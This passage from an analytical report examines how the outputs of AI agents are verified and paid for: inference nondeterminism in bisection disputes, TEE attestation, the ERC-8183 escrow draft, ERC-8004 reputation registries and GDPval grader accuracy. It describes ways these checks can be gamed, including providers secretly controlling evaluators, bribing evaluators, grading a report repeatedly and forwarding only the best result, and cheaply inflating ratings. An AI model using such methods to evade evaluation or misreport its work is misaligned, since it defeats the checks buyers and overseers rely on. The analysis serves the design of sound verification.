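since 8¹⁰ is only about 1.07 billion, while 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. Splitting into halves would take 32 rounds. A contract on the blockchain then checks the single remaining step, and the loser forfeits its collateral.

The method would need only 15 rounds for eight trillion steps, which is very roughly the arithmetic needed to generate a 500-token verdict with an 8-billion-parameter model. The description comes from AgentChain itself, which demonstrated the connection to ERC-8004 on a test network.

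At least one capable challenger must re-run the job in time, and it needs the model's weights and the rubric to do so. A funding agency with a secret rubric could not let just anyone challenge its scores. The challenger also needs copies of the web pages the evaluator agent saw, because a supplier may have changed its prices since then.

### Why honest runs differ

Bisection assumes that two honest runs of the same job match exactly, but language models often produce different outputs from the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software usually chooses at random among likely next tokens. An operator can limit this variation by fixing the random seed or by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study in which outputs still differed with both precautions.

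The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the batch's size can change the numerical result for each request. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too.

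These differences seem infrequent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds diverged at only a few token positions. A buyer who compares scores may be able to tolerate that, but in a bisection game a single differing position changes the state hash, so an honest operator could lose its stake because the server was busy.

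Engineers can make the runs identical, but doing so slows them down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, obtained bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B by making the calculation independent of batch size. This reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces identical results only for the requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on how many there are.

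Alternatively, a checker can tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output. If each verdict has 500 tokens, the checker must test 10 to 20 verdicts as a batch, so an operator that used a cheaper model for one important report might escape notice. A more sensitive variant compares the model's internal values and can detect some deviations from a single token.

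A TEE avoids the problem because the reader doesn't have to reproduce the output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the attestation ties one outcome to one attested state, without showing that the model would always give that outcome. According to the eerful project page, attestation is worthwhile only for computations whose results vary. That claim is too narrow, because outsiders can't re-run even a deterministic evaluator if its weights or rubric are secret.

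Because scores vary, an operator could also grade one report several times in a TEE and forward only the best result. Tsyrulnikov leaves detecting such omissions to an outside log with rules on what the operator must submit.

### A bad rubric, faithfully applied

Suppose the manufacturer's rubric awards 20 points for listing a certificate number for each supplier but doesn't require the certificates to be valid. The provider agent lists ten numbers, three of them expired, and the evaluator agent awards all 20 points. The attestation is still entirely correct. Four TEEs from four companies would produce four valid receipts for the same undeserved points, and a challenger who re-ran the job would get the same result.

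Bicakci writes that attesting a flawed rubric proves only that the evaluator applied it consistently. The same is true of a model that judges the work poorly. South and colleagues likewise consider a proof of an evaluation only as useful as the evaluation itself, and Chueayen writes that no evidence format can prove a decision correct.

The eerful developers test their graders before finalizing the bundle. Each grader must correctly classify at least nine of ten examples, of which five are good and five are bad. A grader that is right 80% of the time would pass this test on the first attempt 38% of the time, and the developers can revise the prompt and retest it on the same ten examples. Once the grader passes, every receipt proves that this exact grader ran, including on reports it misjudges.

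## ERC-8183 and the evaluator that releases payment

Misjudging a report does more damage when the verdict also releases the payment. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Under the standard, a client locks money in a contract, a provider submits work, and one named evaluator decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the client. The proposal dates from 25 February 2026 and was still a draft in October.

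*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, reports that ERC-8183 was proposed in response to more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform, Virtuals, with no escrow or verification. Nobody has audited that figure.

### States and calls

Suppose the manufacturer offers $1,000 for the supplier comparison, in a token that tracks the dollar. It calls the function `createJob` with a description, an expiry time, and the blockchain addresses of the provider and the evaluator. Once the two sides have set the price, the manufacturer calls `fund`, and the contract takes the $1,000. The provider agent writes the report and calls `submit`. The evaluator then calls either `complete`, which pays the provider, or `reject`, which refunds the manufacturer.

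| State | Who can act | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client or provider sets the price; client funds or cancels the job | With the client |
| Funded | Provider submits; evaluator can reject; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry | In the contract |
| Submitted | Evaluator completes or rejects; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry | In the contract |
| Completed | Nobody | With the provider, minus any fees |
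| Rejected | Nobody | With the client |
| Expired | Nobody | With the client |

The contract has no field for a score, so the evaluator has to turn a score such as 87 out of 100 into complete or reject, using a pass mark that isn't recorded in the contract. The payment is also all or nothing. In its undated announcement *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, OKX, a crypto company that has joined the project, proposes releasing money in stages, with an approval before each milestone payment.

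The draft requires the client to state the price it expects when it funds the job, so that nobody can raise the price at the last moment, but the reference code printed with the draft omits this check. A provider could change the price from $1,000 to $1,500 just before the payment goes through, if the client has authorised the contract to take that much. Whoever deploys the reference contract can also replace its code and change the fees on jobs that clients have already funded.

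### Where the two hashes go

When the provider calls submit, it supplies a 32-byte value called deliverable, which refers to the work and is typically a hash of the file. When the evaluator calls complete or reject, it can supply another 32-byte value called reason, such as the hash of an evaluation record. The reference code writes both values to the blockchain's event log rather than storing them with the job. Outside software can read this log.

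For the invented records shown earlier, the deliverable would be the report's hash, a41c..., and the reason would be a hash of the evaluation record eval-0058. The buyer could then check that the report hashes to the deliverable, that the evaluation record hashes to the reason, and that the output hash inside that record matches the deliverable. Each job accepts only one submission, so the job number connects the verdict to one deliverable value. The buyer also has to know which hash algorithm each party used, because the draft doesn't specify one.

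The contract checks only that the call comes from the right address and that the job is in the right state. It doesn't check that a file with the submitted hash exists, that the client received it, that the evaluator opened it, or that the reason refers to anything. It pays even if the evaluator leaves the reason empty. During an April 2026 test, Demsys, which develops software for the draft, told a provider in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* (2026) that any 32-byte hash representing its output would do. The contract would apply the same checks to a paid job.

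Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) review payment and verification systems for agents in *SoK*. They distinguish recording evidence from using it to determine payment, which requires the contract to validate the evidence and pay accordingly. None of the twelve systems and standards they examined fully met their criterion for limiting the acceptance of work that breaks the agreed terms. Seven met it in part or under extra conditions, and five did not meet it.

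Under ERC-8183, a client can narrow this gap by naming another smart contract as the evaluator. That contract could, for example, verify a zero-knowledge proof before it calls `complete`. This works for checking a calculation, but a program can hardly prove that a report recommends the right supplier.

### Who may act as evaluator

The client may name itself as evaluator. This is quick and needs no third party, which suits small jobs between companies that trust each other. But the manufacturer could then read a good report, call reject and take back its $1,000. Crapis and colleagues say that a client can't withdraw the money on its own after funding the job, which protects a provider that has started work. The provider loses that protection when the client is also the evaluator, because the evaluator can reject the job even before the provider submits anything.

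The provider can cheat in a similar way if it secretly controls the evaluator through a second address. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion described this attack in April 2026. The provider submits worthless work and approves it as the evaluator, and the job reaches Completed with a normal-looking history. A contract can check that the two addresses differ, but not whether one person controls both.

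Fees can also bias an evaluator that nobody has bribed. The reference code pays the evaluator only when it approves. With a 5% fee, the evaluator would earn $50 for approving the supplier report and nothing for rejecting it. Around the start of May, Demsys proposed in the *ERC-8183* discussion that evaluators receive the same fee for either verdict, because the work is the same, and nothing if the job expires. However, Demsys's April software gave the evaluator a positive reputation signal for an approval and none for a rejection, which creates the same bias.

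The draft's security section states that a malicious evaluator can arbitrarily complete or reject a submitted job, and it recommends reputation or staking for high-value jobs. The draft includes no dispute resolution or arbitration, and rejection and expiry are final.

### When the evaluator doesn't answer

If the evaluator does nothing before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund. The manufacturer gets its $1,000 back even if the report was excellent and it already has a copy. The provider loses as much as it would from a rejection, and the outcome is harder to challenge because there is no signed verdict to dispute. Sun and colleagues conclude that ERC-8183 doesn't guarantee that acceptable work can be accepted, because if the evaluator refuses to act, the provider has no other way to get the work accepted within a fixed time.

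An evaluator can also fail to answer by accident. In early April, the evaluation service ThoughtProof reached a favourable verdict on its first test job, but it couldn't use the assigned wallet to call `complete`, as it explained in the *ERC-8183* discussion. Another evaluator, Agent Health Monitor (AHM), stopped watching for jobs that month after a server error.

In March, a reputation provider suggested a remedy in the *ERC-8183* discussion. The evaluation service would post its verdict to an evaluator contract, and anyone could then trigger the payment or refund. The service would only have to be online to post the verdict before expiry.

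A single expiry time covers both the work and its evaluation, so a provider that submits ten minutes before expiry leaves the evaluator ten minutes. However, the `complete` function in the reference code doesn't check the time, so the evaluator can still approve a job after expiry until somebody claims the refund. If the approval and the refund claim arrive together, whichever the blockchain processes first determines who gets the money.

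A client can also block approval through a hook, an optional contract it selects when creating the job. A failing hook can block the evaluator's call but not the refund. The reference code accepts only hooks that its administrator has approved, and a provider would benefit from inspecting the hook before starting work.

Refunding the client by default means that a provider can do the work and go unpaid because the evaluator never responded. If the contract paid the provider by default, the client could pay for an empty file because the evaluator was offline. With neither default, the contract would hold the money indefinitely if the evaluator never responded.

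### Verdicts about the provider instead of the work

An evaluator can answer promptly and honestly without judging the deliverable. SENTINEL is a service that sells signed verdicts for ERC-8183 jobs. According to its specification, the verdicts cover the provider's record of payment and delivery but do not verify that the specific deliverable is correct. A verdict request includes the job number, the provider's address, the blockchain and the amount in escrow, but has no field for the deliverable. A provider with a good record would therefore pass even if it submitted an empty page.

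The default pass mark is 60 out of 100. It rises to 65 for jobs worth at least $1,000, 70 from $10,000 and 75 from $100,000. A provider with a score of 63 would fail on the manufacturer's job but pass if the requester declared the job's value as $900. The signed verdict shows which pass mark SENTINEL applied, so a reader can compare it with the amount in the contract.

SENTINEL also rejects a provider that has a verified incident or too little evidence. A new provider could therefore deliver a perfect report and still lose its fee. In every case, SENTINEL supplies a hash of its evidence for the reason field. Someone who sees only a completed job and a reason hash could easily assume the evaluator had inspected the work.

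AHM takes a similar approach, and two of its tests show how much the verdict depends on rules that the contract has no access to. In April, a provider submitted a message to report that it had processed 4,200 records. AHM gave the provider's wallet, which was new and had no history, 58 out of 100, a grade D, and rejected the job without judging the message. Demsys pointed out that an evaluator that checked the output would have accepted the job.

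Around the end of April, AHM gave another wallet without a history the same score and grade. This time it approved the job, because its own software had flagged the evidence as insufficient. AHM said such cases should lead to a hold in future, but the contract has no function for a hold, and waiting eventually leads to a refund.

ThoughtProof does examine the deliverable. In a test it reported in March, two of three language models approved the work, for an agreement score of 0.667. The pass mark was 0.700, so the evaluator rejected the job. ThoughtProof raises the pass mark to 0.80 for medical or legal work and 0.90 where lives are at risk, and it acknowledges that it hasn't calibrated these levels with data. If the score is simply the share of models that approve, a panel of three must approve unanimously to meet any of the three pass marks.

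### Stakes, warm-up periods and random assignment

Demsys has built a registry that selects the evaluator when the client doesn't name one. When Demsys announced it in the *ERC-8183* discussion in early April, the registry was on a testnet, a practice blockchain whose tokens have no monetary value. Evaluators deposit tokens as a stake, then wait 1 to 30 days before they can receive jobs. They can lose the stake for a provably wrong verdict. The contract picks an evaluator pseudo-randomly, and a larger stake raises the chance of being picked.

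According to Demsys, the stake and the warm-up make it expensive to create large numbers of disposable evaluators, while the draw stops the client from choosing a friendly one. If selection is proportional to stake, evaluator i has a chance of

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where s is each eligible evaluator's stake. A provider that secretly owns 10% of the total has a 10% chance of judging its own job. Over 20 jobs, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Dividing its stake among several addresses wouldn't improve those odds, a property that Sun and colleagues also note in Kleros, a dispute system with staked jurors.

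The tests were too small to show whether any of this works against an attacker. Demsys ran both of the registry's first evaluators. By 13 April, the pool consisted of ThoughtProof and AHM, each with 100 free test tokens. ThoughtProof was the provider in the two jobs that tested the draw, so the contract excluded it and picked AHM both times. This confirmed that a provider can't use its registered address to judge its own job, but the result wasn't random because AHM was the only eligible candidate.

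Demsys deployed a new version on 15 May with a fixed evaluation fee, and suspended the staking requirement while it prepared for an external audit. It planned to settle the audit's scope by 14 July, according to the *ERC-8183* discussion. By late August, it was rescheduling that work (*ERC-8183*) and had given no new date.

Another project, CardZero, was already running a beta in May. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, it advised users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until an external audit was complete. Demsys described CardZero there as the first production deployment it knew of.

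### How large a stake has to be

Demsys says that an evaluator's loss has to exceed its gain from corruption. Because an evaluator may get away with a false approval, the stake itself has to be much larger than the gain. Let G be the value of a false approval to the provider, p the probability that somebody catches it, and S the evaluator's stake. The provider can offer a bribe of up to G. An evaluator that accepts gains G and loses pS on average, so the stake deters it only if

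pS > G, or S > G / p

For the supplier report, suppose a false approval is worth $1,000 to the provider and the chance of detection is 10%. The stake then has to exceed $1,000 / 0.10 = $10,000, or ten times the price of the job. A stake of $1,001 would be enough only if somebody caught every false approval.

The calculation assumes that a caught evaluator keeps the bribe, loses its whole stake and faces no other penalty. If it also had to return the bribe, the threshold would fall to $9,000. If it instead stood to lose $4,000 in future business, a stake of just over $6,000 would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator cares only about its average gain and that the stake keeps its value. Demsys uses its own token for stakes, so a fall in the token's price would weaken the deterrent.

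Another assumption is that each stake covers one bribe at a time. Suppose the evaluator accepts ten bribes of $1,000 before anyone checks, and loses the same stake if at least one is caught. If each bribe has an independent 10% chance of being caught, the chance of losing the stake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The stake now has to exceed $10,000 / 0.65, or roughly $15,400. A registry would have to limit the total value of the jobs that one stake can cover.

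The 10% chance of detection is the hardest number to justify. Someone has to establish that the verdict was wrong before the stake can be taken, and two competent buyers might disagree about a supplier recommendation. Re-running the evaluation could expose an operator that didn't follow its declared procedure, but not one whose procedure is lenient. If the chance of detection were 1%, a $1,000 job would require a stake of more than $100,000.

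Large stakes also deter honest evaluators if the penalties are unreliable. With a $10,000 stake and a 1% chance per job of losing it unjustly, an honest evaluator would lose an average of $100 per job. Demsys originally used a 0.5% fee, with a proposed 80% share for the evaluator, so the evaluator would earn $4 on a $1,000 job. Even with no other costs, the work would be worthwhile only if unjust penalties affected fewer than one job in 2,500.

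The same arithmetic applies to a client that bribes the evaluator to reject good work, since the client keeps both the report and the money. Taking the evaluator's stake doesn't automatically compensate the victim in either case. Contributors to the discussion are developing a separate draft, ERC-8210, under which a client could claim against collateral that the provider has locked up. A record that an evaluator lost its stake could support such a claim, but the first version of that record didn't include the job number, which Demsys added on 10 April.

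### A common format for the reason

The evidence behind a verdict would be easier to use if every evaluator presented it the same way. In April, a contributor to the discussion noted that nobody can compare the records of two evaluators of the same type of job. The contributor proposed a format for signed statements that includes a score from 0 to 1,000, a measure of confidence, and rules for how the statement loses weight over time. A hook could block a job's completion if the evaluator's statement didn't follow the format.

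In June, version 0.2 of ERC-8274, a draft for verifying AI computations, specified a verification digest for the reason field, as its author explained in the *ERC-8183* discussion. Bakugo32, the Demsys developer, also published an optional mapping between evaluation results and the job's fields. By August, several contributors favoured a reason field containing a single hash in a fixed form. Anyone could recompute the hash from the evidence, and the standard would not interpret it.

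This would help a buyer find and check the evidence after a payment, but the payment would not depend on the evidence unless a hook or an evaluator contract also checked it. Crapis and colleagues still leave the reason optional.

### The case for keeping the standard small

Supporters of a small standard argue that the contract shouldn't combine evaluators' findings when it can't verify them. A contract could average five scores, but it couldn't check whether the five evaluators had read the report. The extra code would also make mistakes more likely in a program that holds other people's money.

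Jobs differ too much for one method of evaluation. A simple program can check whether a data file has all the required columns, while a supplier recommendation may need a language model or a purchasing expert to judge it. All of these evaluators can use the same two calls, complete and reject. Users who want more protection can add it without changing the standard. For example, the manufacturer could name an evaluator contract that waits 48 hours for objections and sends contested reports to a panel before it releases the money.

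Some critics think the draft is still too large. A contributor from Alkahest, a competing escrow system, argued in the *ERC-8183* discussion that the standard should begin with a funded job and leave price negotiations to each implementation. The contributor also wanted rejected jobs to be able to reopen. Under the draft, a provider can't correct its work after submitting it, so it can lose its entire fee over one wrong price in a report. A supporter of the draft replied that providers should make revisions before submission, when they can still ask for feedback.

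The argument for a small standard is convincing for scores and evidence formats, because the contract couldn't judge their contents anyway. It is weaker for choices that affect the evaluator's incentives in every job, such as whether a rejection earns a fee. The draft already favours approvals, because it allows a fee to be taken from the escrow only when a job is completed, and the reference code applies the same rule to the evaluator's fee. An implementer that wanted to pay evaluators for rejections from the escrow, as Demsys proposed, would have to depart from the draft.

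## The ERC-8004 registries of agents and checks on their work

A verdict under ERC-8183 settles one job. A buyer who is choosing a provider for the next job would also like to know how earlier ones went. *ERC-8004*, which Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, describes three public registries that could hold this history:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file with the agent's description and contact points.
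- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
- The Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

Each registry is a smart contract, and the proposers expect one copy of each per blockchain. An agent's number is a token that its owner can sell. Feedback stays with the number after a sale, so a customer who sees months of good reviews may be dealing with someone who bought the number last week.

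### Following one validation request

The proposers have since revised the text. Under the newer version on Ethereum's standards site, a check of the supplier report would work like this:

1. The provider's operator puts everything the evaluator needs into one file, including the buyer's instruction and the report, and publishes it outside the blockchain.
2. It hashes the file and calls `validationRequest` with the evaluator's blockchain address, the provider agent's number, the file's location and the hash.
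3. The evaluator agent downloads the file, checks it against the hash and judges the report.
4. It calls `validationResponse` with the same hash and a whole number from 0 to 100, such as 87. It can add a tag, a link to an evidence file and that file's hash.

Only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, and only the evaluator address named in the request can answer it. The registry stores the request hash, the evaluator's address, the agent's number, the response, the tag and the time of the last update. The request and evidence files are stored off the chain, so someone has to keep them available. The evidence file is optional, so an evaluator can submit a score such as 87 without any evidence.

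The August 2025 version deleted pending requests after a set time and refused later answers. The newer version has no deadline, and the evaluator can answer the same request more than once. If it gives a score of 61 and later 87, a contract that queries the registry gets 87, while the 61 remains in the event log.

The provider chooses the evaluator, so it could ask several and advertise the best result. The registry makes this easier to notice because anyone can list all of an agent's requests, including those that received low scores or no answer. The list doesn't include the agent's private tests. As under ERC-8183, the provider could also control the evaluator's address.

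In the 2025 discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer who had written an escrow contract for the registry found another weakness. The hash covers finished work, so the two sides can't use it to identify a task in advance. Suppose the manufacturer's escrow pays out on any response above 80 from a certain evaluator. The provider could submit a comparison of two suppliers instead of ten, get a 95 and collect the money. The developer asked for a task identifier both sides could set beforehand. Someone replied that the registry was only for logging checks that happen elsewhere. The newer text still has no task identifier, so the evaluator would need to get the original order from the buyer.

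### What a response of 78 means

Two evaluators can give the same number for different reasons. In the 2026 *ERC-8004* discussion, a contributor who runs a service that reviews actions before an agent takes them showed how its verdicts would fit the registry. In the example, a verdict of "caution" with a confidence of 0.78 has a response of 78. A reader who took the 78 for a grade would think the action was rated fairly well. If the number simply repeats the confidence, a more confident warning would produce a higher number, which that reader would mistake for a better grade.

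The contributor suggested a short list of tags to distinguish judgements from re-executions, hardware attestations and zero-knowledge proofs. Disputed judgements are hard to penalise through a stake, so the contributor would instead rely on the evaluator's public record, with every verdict published before its outcome is known.

*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would let a client avoid relying on a single evaluator by requesting a certain number of evaluators from a minimum number of separate operators, by a deadline. Each evaluator signs its verdict, and the network publishes the signed verdicts as a bundle. A contributor acknowledged that the bundle would not reveal a verdict that the network had left out. One remedy is a public rule that determines which evaluators must answer. A missing verdict would then be visible, although the evaluator might only have been offline.

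### No Validation Registry on the main networks

The Validation Registry runs on test networks. Quicknode (2026), an infrastructure company with an online explorer for ERC-8004, listed it as "mainnet pending" on 26 April. 0G Labs (2026) reported that its blockchain was added to the official code repository in June, with only the identity and reputation contracts. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no mainnet deployment of the registry on the three blockchains they studied. They still describe it as pending in a revision from late September or later.

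The study's results concern registered agents and client feedback. It had no validation records to examine, so it could not measure whether independent evaluators score work accurately.

### Who has registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registries' launch in January and February to 13 May 2026. They also collected transaction costs, the files that these events link to, and payments made through x402, a protocol for paying for web requests.

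| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
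| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the endpoints in the second row as live, but the researchers counted agents whose file declared at least one service. A declared service may not answer, so the share of working agents could be lower still.

Many registrations are empty. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. One description of a trading agent appears, with small variations, in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Mass registration can have an ordinary explanation, since some platforms register agents and then distribute them. An account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agent tokens, each to a different address.

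### Ratings without a common scale

The feedback rules changed between the newer text and the deployed contracts. In the text, a client needed the agent's signed permission to leave feedback, and the score had to be between 0 and 100. The function documented in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, a software library reference, requires no permission and accepts a positive or negative number with a chosen number of decimals. A provider can no longer block an unhappy client's feedback, but anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can now rate an agent they have never used.

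Clients use the number for different things. On Base, 730 records contained revenue figures, and values above 100 ran to roughly 5,000. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale. An average of all these numbers means very little. Quicknode's explorer therefore counts only values from 0 to 100 with tags that look like scores.

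A record can meet those conditions and still contain little information. Quicknode displays one from 7 February that gives 100 points and the tag "cost-effective" to an agent on Base. Its comment reads, "Basically, Capminal's governance is clearer thanks to ERC-8004 attestations." The comment mentions no job, price or payment. The explorer also shows a warning that the comment file doesn't match its recorded hash.

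### The cost of changing a score

The reputation contract can return an average, and one extreme rating is enough to move it. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single new rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

brings the average to any target τ. With four ratings averaging 85, one rating of 110 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

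If the reader ignores values above 100, the attacker needs

k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)⌉

ratings of 100. For the same four ratings, that is 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. The median agent on each chain needed only one to reach 90, and 68 to 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer. Quicknode's filter would stop the rating of −155,000 but not a few extra 100s.

The median cost in the table is therefore the transaction fee for one rating. On Base, the median agent with payments that the researchers could attribute had received $0.70 through x402, 259 times that fee. An attack is cheap relative to those earnings, but it may not be profitable, because an attacker can't expect to capture everything an agent has earned.

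These attacks affect only readers who count ratings from strangers. The contract's summary function requires a list of reviewers, so the manufacturer could list only companies it trusts. But few buyers will recognise anyone among a few thousand blockchain addresses. The proposers expected other developers to build systems that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues write that these don't exist yet.

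### Feedback without evidence of a transaction

A client can attach proof of payment or a link to the task to its feedback, but the contract doesn't require or check either one. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of feedback on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of it on BSC had neither.

The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had made payments without mentioning them. Only 6.2% had sent any payment of the type x402 uses, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test is conservative for x402 payments, as the researchers say, because it accepts a payment to anyone, including an agent the reviewer never rated. But clients who used a free service, paid in another way or paid from a second wallet would also look as if they had never been customers. A reader can therefore verify little of the feedback, but can't tell from this test how much of it is invented.

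### How the study detected coordination

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent this currency to each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to a common source. They flagged reviewers with the same source as a Sybil group, meaning one party posing as many. They combined groups across the three chains and ignored funding from smart contracts.

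This method can flag people who don't know each other. Exchanges often pay customers' withdrawals from shared wallets, so two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange could have the same first funder. A platform that gives new users a small starting balance would link them in the same way. The paper doesn't discuss exchange wallets or give a false-positive rate.

On Base, 770 feedback records included a payment proof, and the method flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 cite an authorisation that matches an actual payment, and in all but one case the money went to the escrow of a single platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 612 flagged records (669 + 713 − 770) therefore refer to real payments. The funding data doesn't show whether the reviewers paid to make fake reviews look genuine or were ordinary customers whose wallets had a common funder.

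The method also misses some coordinated reviewers. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, which the main rule ignores. Each wallet gave 100 points to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The researchers found this group by tracing the contract's transactions back to the operator.

In the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, 74% of all feedback on the chain, covering only 312 agents. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. The wallets are very unlikely to belong to 20 independent clients. They could belong to an automated monitoring service, in which case the reviews would be coordinated but not necessarily dishonest.

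Removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on BSC and Base with no feedback. Among agents that still had feedback, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base, so the flagged reviews did not always raise agents' scores. The unflagged reviews are not necessarily genuine, since a reviewer needs only a separate source of funds to avoid being flagged.

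A second study, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covers Ethereum up to 9 June. It found a positive association between activity on the blockchain and adjusted reputation. This doesn't show that highly rated agents do better work, because an operator can also create activity cheaply.

### Recommendations and the proposers' response

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

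| Problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Empty registrations look like working agents | Define one test for a live agent and hide those that fail it |
| Ratings use different scales | Register a unit and permitted range for each tag |
| One rating can move the average | Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence |
| Feedback isn't tied to a transaction | Require a verifiable payment or task, or at least mark feedback that has one |
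| Influence costs almost nothing | Make it cost more as the value at risk rises, for example through a stake |
| One party can use many wallets | Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group's influence |

They have not built or tested these changes, and several would work only in combination. A rated agent on Base has about four feedback records, so an attacker could control the median by adding five, at a cost of a little over one cent. Limiting each funder's influence would make that harder, but it could force thousands of honest customers of one exchange to share a single reviewer's weight. Requiring a payment would add less than the full payment to the cost of a fake review, because a provider that pays itself loses only the fees.

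The researchers disclosed their findings to the standard's proposers and incorporated the feedback they received into the paper. They don't report what the feedback was or whether the proposers plan to adopt any of the changes, and the proposers don't appear to have replied publicly. The proposers had already conceded in the newer text of the standard that fake clients could inflate an agent's reputation. Some developers have meanwhile made their own changes. Nuwa's version of the contracts limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

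## Evaluator models compared with expert graders on GDPval

Measuring how often an evaluator's scores are right requires collecting finished work, having experts in the field judge it, and comparing their verdicts with the evaluator's. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a collection of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and an expert needs nearly seven hours on average to complete one.

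### Blind comparisons by professionals

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which ranks models on GDPval tasks, reproduces a task for an audio technician. The task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with icons for every amplifier and microphone and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Only someone who knows stage setups can easily tell whether a sound crew could work from the plan.

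OpenAI graded each model's work by giving a professional from the task's occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled results to rank. The main figures compare each model's result with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three professionals grade every result, which makes nine comparisons per model and task. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

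A comparison shows which result an expert prefers, but the losing result may still be usable. OpenAI had other experts rate the GPT-5 results that had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker, and a manufacturer might still pay for a supplier report of that quality.

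### The automated grader

Expert grading is slow, so OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 that compares the same pairs of results. Each verdict becomes a number: 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A the automated grader's, their agreement is the average of

1 − |H − A|

Two opposite verdicts count as 0 agreement, and a tie paired with a clear preference counts as 0.5. Over three passes through the tasks, the evaluator model's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%.

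Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% without opening a file. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above 50% and the experts score 20.8 points above it, so the automated grader's margin is about three quarters of a second expert's.

Agreement with an expert also isn't the same as being right, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the answer with probability q. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

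q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This gives q ≈ 0.82. By the same reasoning, a grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time is correct about 74% of the time. These are rough estimates because some comparisons are much harder than others and some have no right answer.

A grader's high rate of agreement with experts may reflect easy comparisons more than the grader's skill. Experts rated GPT-4o's work above the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a program that always preferred the human would agree with them up to 87.5% of the time, depending on the number of ties. On GPT-5's work, which won 39% of the time, the same program would reach 61% at most. Patwardhan and colleagues found both kinds of agreement highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's.

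The figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks. Some required internet access, which the grader didn't have, and others involved programming languages it couldn't run or sounds it couldn't interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

### Newer graders on the same tasks

Later projects have graded GDPval work with newer models, but they mostly report on consistency. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for predicting how long tasks take people, used Gemini 3 Pro to score results from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 as success. The model never saw the professionals' own versions, and the paper calls its scores "at best a proxy" for expert preferences.

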